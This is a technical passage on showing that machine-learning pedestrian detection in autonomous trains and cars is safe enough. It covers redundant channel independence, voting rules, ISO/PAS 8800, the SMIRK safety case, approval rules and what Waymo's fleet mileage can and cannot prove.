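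Gleirscher and colleagues test whether the two channels are independent by identifying the pixels essential to each channel's result and applying a chi-squared test for statistical dependence. If the channels rely on related pixels, developers retrain or redesign the network. The test is a doubtful substitute for comparing the channels' misses, because two channels that correctly detect a fallen tree should both rely on the pixels showing it, and two channels that use different pixels may still both miss a grey object on grey gravel. Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera, but the assessment assumes that at least one channel recognises such conditions and stops the train.

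A probabilistic model of the module then gives the hazard rate. Voter and sensor faults do not significantly affect the result, so the calculation reduces to a few multiplications.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | 4% | Assumption guided by published results |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.16% | 0.04², if independent |
| All three modules miss it | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0016³, if independent |
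| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 per day | Assumption |
| Hazard rate | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | Product of the last two values |

The result is nearly 300 times better than the limit. A single module would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 1,000 times the limit. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.)

The correlations from the Wuppertal experiments would change this conclusion. If the two channels in each module had a correlation of 0.25, a module would miss 1.1% of obstacles instead of 0.16%. Even with three fully independent modules, the hazard rate would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the limit. Causes that make all six channels miss the same obstacle matter more. If 1% of one channel's misses had such a cause, the hazard rate would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 330 times the limit. The hazard rate would stay within the limit only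 if no more than about one in 33,000 of a channel's misses were common to all six.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that the European railway standard for such systems accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. They therefore propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Its failure model can include errors from imperfect machine learning.

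### Looser targets for trains

The target considered in more recent railway work is much less demanding. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that published risk analyses call for SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. The German project safe.trAIn considers it appropriate for the system to fail in 1% of the cases where it is needed. One reason to reconsider stricter targets is that human drivers often cannot stop in time. In a study cited in the paper, drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

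With a 1% target for the combined miss rate, the two channels don't need to be almost perfectly independent. If each misses 4% of obstacles, they would meet the target as long as the correlation between their misses is no more than about 0.22. Engineers could also test the combined system directly, since 299 independent obstacle encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that it meets the target. The illustrative car's limit of 10⁻⁶ per encounter is 10,000 times stricter.

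The railway calculation does not transfer directly to roads. A train follows a known track, so it has to decide whether an object lies on that track, and it needs to detect obstacles at different distances than a car does. Gleirscher's train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, while the illustrative car has an encounter every hour. The train also stops when its modules disagree, and stopping is a safe state for it. A car that brakes hard in traffic whenever its channels disagree may cause a rear-end collision.

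Thomas and Conrad conclude that a single learned component will not be enough for most safety-critical uses. Besides parallel networks, they suggest pairing a network with a conventional program that checks it, or comparing its output with maps and position data. These checks may share fewer causes of error with the network, but a map won't show a pedestrian who has just stepped onto the road.

### Voting rules and needless braking

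Braking when either channel reports a person reduces misses but lets each channel's false alarms through. Suppose each channel misses one encounter in 1,000 and falsely reports a person in one of 1,000 comparable scenes without anyone in the car's path. If all errors are independent, the common voting rules give these results:

| The car brakes if a person is reported by | Missed encounters | False alarms |
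|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two channels | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two channels | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| At least two of three channels | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 333,000 |
| Any of three channels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 333 |

Werling and colleagues say that two-out-of-three voting is often a suitable compromise, because one sensor's error cannot suppress necessary braking or cause needless braking. For the illustrative car, the rule narrowly fails to meet the limit on misses. To meet it, each channel would have to miss no more than one encounter in about 1,700. Shared false alarms also weaken the rule. If two of the three channels use cameras, a life-size figure on a poster could deceive both, and they would outvote a lidar that correctly detects a flat surface.

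If the car brakes whenever either channel calls for it, the limit on needless braking is harder to meet. In the worked example for Annex C of the SOTIF standard, the car may brake needlessly once in 8 million kilometres. With two equally good channels, each may cause needless braking only once in 16 million kilometres. A second channel can shorten the test for misses only if the channels are independent, and it does not shorten the road test for needless braking.

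In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) show how to assess a set of detectors before choosing a voting rule. They calculate the share of results that at least one detector gets right and the share that all get right. Any voting rule's performance must lie between these two values. It cannot exceed the first because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. In the nuScenes data of Cao and colleagues, at least one sensor found 62.9% of the pedestrians and both found 28.4%, so any vote on these two outputs would miss at least 37.1% of the pedestrians.

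A car can also respond in stages, slowing gently when one channel detects a person and braking fully when two do. This makes false alarms less dangerous but gives up part of the benefit of the second channel. If one channel detects a pedestrian when the illustrative car is three seconds away and the other channel never does, the car will start to slow at 2 m/s² after half a second's delay and still hit the pedestrian at about 26 km/h.

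## Safety cases, approval and evidence from the road

A manufacturer that has tested its segmenter and added a second channel still has to write a safety case that connects the results to injuries. It then has to get permission to sell the car, and afterwards check how it performs on the road. A specification for the AI part of this work has existed since December 2024.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

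ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and SOTIF to components that use AI, mainly those that learn from data. It leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that engineers must analyse the whole system and write its requirements before they apply ISO/PAS 8800. The illustrative car's limit of one missed encounter in a million is therefore an input to this process.

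*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the requirements and applies them to a camera network that finds traffic signs. The table applies some of them to the segmenter.

| Subject | Requirement | For the segmenter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Trace each one to a system requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of insufficiency | Link the permitted miss rate to the tolerable injury rate |
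| Data | Analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, and specify countermeasures | Record more wheelchair users if the training images contain too few |
| Testing | Give every test case pass/fail criteria, and test the component alone and in the integrated system | Count missed encounters in recordings, then test the complete car |
| Assurance argument | Argue that the chosen measures are effective | Explain why retraining on glare and slowing down in low sun are enough |

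Developers still have to follow ISO 26262 for hardware faults and ordinary programming errors. They must also train the network on one dataset and evaluate it on another. Hawkins advises having people outside the development team create the final test data, but does not list this among the specification's requirements.

If a network does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only part of its input space (the range of conditions and images it may receive), its developers must report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. In Hawkins's example, the network has to reach a score of 0.90 for finding stop signs, and it does so only up to a certain level of artificial haze. The vehicle team could then restrict the car to driving in fog no thicker than that.

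This duty makes it harder to hide a weakness behind an average. If the illustrative segmenter must also meet its limit at night and does not, the developers have to report the failure even when the overall miss rate is low enough. But they can only report on conditions they have tested separately.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no permitted miss rate. In its introduction, ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Each project has to make its own argument. Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The use case gives neither the starting number nor the calculation, so the 95% is only an example. Hawkins then replaces it with the score of 0.90, which combines misses, false alarms and position errors,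 so fewer false alarms could offset more misses.

ISO marked the specification "to be revised" in February 2026 and registered two parts of a full International Standard in October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will contain general requirements, with details on machine learning left to later parts. Work on two technical reports began in June 2026. DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* may offer advice on measuring misses, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* will cover examples. ISO technical reports are informative only, so neither can set a binding limit.

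### SMIRK, a public safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The safety case follows the SOTIF process and AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence for a learned component.

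SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A camera network checks whether the object is a pedestrian and draws a box around it.
3. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects the object if it looks too unlike the training images.
4. A set of rules rejects physically implausible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
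5. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

The ODD is deliberately limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. A driver is present and can brake if SMIRK misses the pedestrian, but cannot counteract needless braking.

The table compares four requirements with the results on the final test data.

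| Requirement | Limit | Camera network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Frames with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. But the last requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, and they compared the result with a limit of 3%. By the written requirement, the camera network alone has too many false detections, and the version with the anomaly detector has too many sequences with repeated misses. The false detections are less serious than they look, because about half of them were children whom the network had found but boxed inaccurately.

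The anomaly detector shows how a safeguard against false alarms can increase misses. It removed every false detection of a cone, cube or similar shape, but multiplied the misses within 50 metres by 18. More than 90% of the additional misses involved one figure, a road worker who did not appear in the training data. SMIRK does not re-evaluate an object after rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can mean that the car never brakes for that person.

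### What the simulated tests support

The pedestrian images come from 4,928 simulated scenarios, in which eight figures walk or run past a stationary car. Three figures appear in the development data, two in the developers' own tests and three in the final test. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network led the final test, which gives it the kind of independence Hawkins recommends.

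The final test has 208,884 images but only 1,848 pedestrian scenarios. The team chose these scenarios as a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances, not at random, and they include only three different people. If they had been independent random encounters and SMIRK had missed none of them, they would have supported a claim that the miss rate is below about one in 600.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all of them and prevented a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely reduced the speed before impact. This encounter would count as a success in a test of the camera network. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of traffic, they would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of encounters.

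Borg and colleagues acknowledge further limits. The simulated background hardly varies, so it contains few things the network could mistake for a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The team did not systematically study how much of the safety case would apply to a real car, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one. The safety case is still useful because outsiders can check the requirements against the results, as with the sequence limit.

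### Seven per cent of frames and one encounter in a million

Borg and colleagues adapted SMIRK's performance requirements, including the 7% limit, from earlier research and checked in simulation that they were workable. They did not derive the limit from a tolerable accident rate. The limit's effect on the illustrative car would depend on how the misses are distributed. The table assumes that the car must decide within the first 15 frames of an encounter.

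| How a 7% frame miss rate arises | Missed encounters | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, one detection needed | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | Far below it |
| Independent misses, three consecutive detections needed | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 39 times as high |
| The same 7% of pedestrians missed in every frame | 7% | 70,000 times as high |

SMIRK's limit on repeated misses narrows this range. If the camera network missed a pedestrian throughout an encounter, every five-frame sequence in that encounter would violate the limit. If all encounters were equally long, this could happen to at most about 1% of pedestrians, which would still be 10,000 times the illustrative car's limit.

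The comparison is strict for SMIRK, which assists a driver who may brake when the system misses. If the driver braked in time in 99 of 100 missed encounters, the permitted rate would rise to one miss in 10,000. A 1% rate of persistent misses would still be 100 times that.

### From a test result to confidence

Burton and colleagues describe a general way to argue from such results. They treat the network's requirements as a contract, with assumptions A about the conditions it works in and guarantees G about what it does there. The network performs well enough if

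P(G | A) > c

where c is the required probability. For the illustrative segmenter, A could be that a person is in the car's path within the ODD, G that the segmenter reports them in time to stop, and c a probability of 99.9999%.

Engineers can't test every input, so they measure performance on a sample and infer that P(G | A) exceeds c. Burton and colleagues identify six places, called assurance claim points, where this inference needs a separate argument.

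| Point | What needs support | Example for the illustrative car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assumptions about the ODD and neighbouring components | Customers' cars have the same camera as the test cars |
| 2 | The network's target is strict enough for the whole car | One miss in a million keeps injuries below 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 3 | The choice of network and training process | The network can recognise people at the required distance |
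| 4 | The training data | The images include people who are partly hidden |
| 5 | The test data | The encounters resemble those customers will have |
| 6 | The result obtained from the test data | No misses in 3.0 million independent encounters |

A measured miss rate belongs at point 6. It does not support points 1 and 2, which concern the rest of the car and its surroundings, and its value depends on point 5. An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 also uses assurance claim points in its example safety argument, according to ISO's table of contents.

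Burton and colleagues object that an ordinary test set can give a good overall estimate without revealing a systematic weakness, such as their detector's reliance on people's legs. The test set also probably shares some of the training data's biases.

They find it unclear how checks of small image changes relate to performance on the road. They conclude that the existing methods provide evidence of only limited value and that engineers need to combine them.

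Engineers can combine four kinds of evidence about a network. Error rates, such as the miss rate, estimate how often it fails. Tests for specific weaknesses, such as sensitivity to glare, help show when it fails. Records of data collection and training show what developers did to prevent failures. Tests of monitors or second channels show how many failures the rest of the car catches.

These kinds of evidence are hard to combine. One option is conservative Bayesian inference, in which the other evidence could set the assessor's confidence before the test. If a thorough review of the training data raised that confidence from 50% to 90%, the illustrative segmenter would need 750,000 encounters without a miss instead of 3.0 million. But nobody has shown that such a review justifies that increase, so the shorter test would rest partly on the assessor's opinion.

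### Three meanings of "certified"

Companies and journalists use "certified" for three different decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What it means for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity with a standard | The company itself or a testing firm | The company met the standard's requirements, which include no permitted miss rate |
| Assessment of the safety case | An expert independent of the developers | The expert found the argument convincing, including any miss rate in it |
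| Type approval | A government authority | The manufacturer may sell this type of vehicle |

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A testing firm can certify that a company's development process conforms to ISO 26262 regardless of how often the segmentation network misses people. An assessor can also examine whether the test encounters were independent, but another assessor may reach a different conclusion. Neither the certificate nor the assessment allows anyone to sell the car where the law requires type approval.

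The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states such as California issue permits for driverless operation.

### SOTIF in the approval rules

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Under the regulation, assessors should be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 version of the SOTIF standard, but approval does not require a certificate of conformity with either.

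The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at no more than 5 km/h. This tests the whole car, regardless of which sensor detects the pedestrian. If an authority ran the test ten times without a collision, the result would support only the claim that the failure rate in that scenario is below 26%.

The European Commission's Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles uses SOTIF's terms and requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. The Commission suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may use another if they can justify it. That figure covers deaths from all hazards together, so the illustrative car's limit of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour from a single hazard is stricter. In either case, the manufacturer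 has to translate the figure into a requirement for the segmenter.

In Germany, a driverless vehicle needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and a state authority must approve the area where the vehicle will drive. Tying permission to particular roads makes it easier to argue that encounters in testing resemble those in operation. The German rules rely on the SOTIF standard, which sets no permitted miss rate, so the manufacturer has to propose and defend one.

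More recent rules put more weight on evidence from operation. In June 2025, the US road safety agency NHTSA revised its order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The UN forum for vehicle regulations planned to vote in June 2026 on a general regulation for automated driving systems. The drafts combine a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports from cars in service. They set out how to assess the vehicle and its manufacturer, but do not prescribe a miss rate for a perception network.

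### Monitoring after release

SOTIF requires manufacturers to monitor their cars in operation and check whether the risk estimate made at release was right. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the collection of field data, the evaluation of new risks, countermeasures, and the approval of retrained networks. It also calls for regular re-evaluation of the assurance argument. Abbaspour and colleagues note that engineers derive safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies found in operation. For example, if several cars brake late for people carrying large umbrellas, engineers can add a requirement for such pedestrians, collect more recordings of them and test the network again.

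A fleet also meets more conditions than any test can contain. A condition that occurs in one encounter in a million appears about three times in a test of 3.0 million encounters, but about 36 times a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars each driven an hour a day. Fleet data can provide figures that a test of the network can't measure and that the illustrative car's manufacturer had only assumed, such as how often the car has to brake for someone and how often a missed encounter ends in injury.

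The data is useful only if the cars record the moments when the segmenter may have missed someone. The segmenter can't report its own misses, but the car can save a recording whenever the lidar detects a person and the segmenter doesn't, or when the car brakes hard at the last moment. People can then label these short recordings instead of millions of hours of driving. This still leaves out pedestrians whom every sensor missed and who stepped aside in time.

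### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has the best-known record of this kind. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

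The mileage is close to a well-known benchmark. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of US drivers. The calculation is the zero-failure bound with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

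Waymo has not met this benchmark, and a few million more miles would not be enough. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because the human fatality rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The benchmark is also an average over all US roads, including rural highways, while Waymo drives mainly in cities.

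Deaths are so rare that 270 million miles provide little evidence about their rate. The human rate implies about three deaths over that distance, and half that rate implies one or two. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Kalra and Paddock use a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which would mean about 208 injuries over Waymo's distance. A reduction of 82% would leave about 37. These are not Waymo's actual figures, because it counts crashes instead of injuries and uses its own comparison group, but they show that such a large difference is very unlikely to be luck. A more serious uncertainty is whether the human drivers are comparable, for example in the roads they use and the share of minor crashes they report. Waymo also did the analysis itself.

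The record therefore supports the conclusion that, on the roads where they drove, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It does not establish how the cars would perform on other kinds of road. It also does not fully apply to their current software, because Waymo has changed the software over those miles.

Events in November 2026 show why the kind of road matters. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

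None of these incidents counts as an injury crash, but under SOTIF, driving into a closed construction site is hazardous behaviour even if nobody is working there. The incidents also made this a known hazardous scenario rather than a hypothetical one, and the response was to restrict the ODD. It is unclear which component was at fault. The cars may have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised it and planned badly.

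### Why a good record does not give the segmenter's miss rate

The same problem arises when no pedestrian is injured. Suppose a fleet has the illustrative car's rates of one encounter per hour and one injury per ten missed encounters. If it drives 270 million miles at an average of 25 km/h, or about 17 million hours, without injuring a pedestrian, the zero-failure bound limits its pedestrian injury rate to at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The complete car then misses at most 1.7 encounters in a million.

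If the car also has a lidar, the segmenter itself may miss far more, because the car brakes whenever the lidar finds the person.

| Segmenter misses that the lidar also misses | Highest segmenter miss rate consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| All | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |

In the last row, the segmenter could miss one encounter in 580 without causing an injury in 270 million miles. The manufacturer would need to know how often both channels miss the same person to calculate the segmenter's miss rate from the fleet's record, and the injury count does not include that.

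Recordings from inside the cars would let the manufacturer count the segmenter misses that the lidar caught. People would check the recordings of encounters in which the lidar detected a person and the segmenter did not. The injury record limits the number of encounters in which both channels missed the person, provided that the estimate of one injury in ten missed encounters is right. Together, the two figures would give an upper limit on the segmenter's miss rate for the software version and roads in question.

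Without such recordings, the manufacturer can't transfer the fleet's record to another car. If it installed the same segmenter in a cheaper car without a lidar, every pedestrian whom only the lidar would have detected would become a missed encounter.
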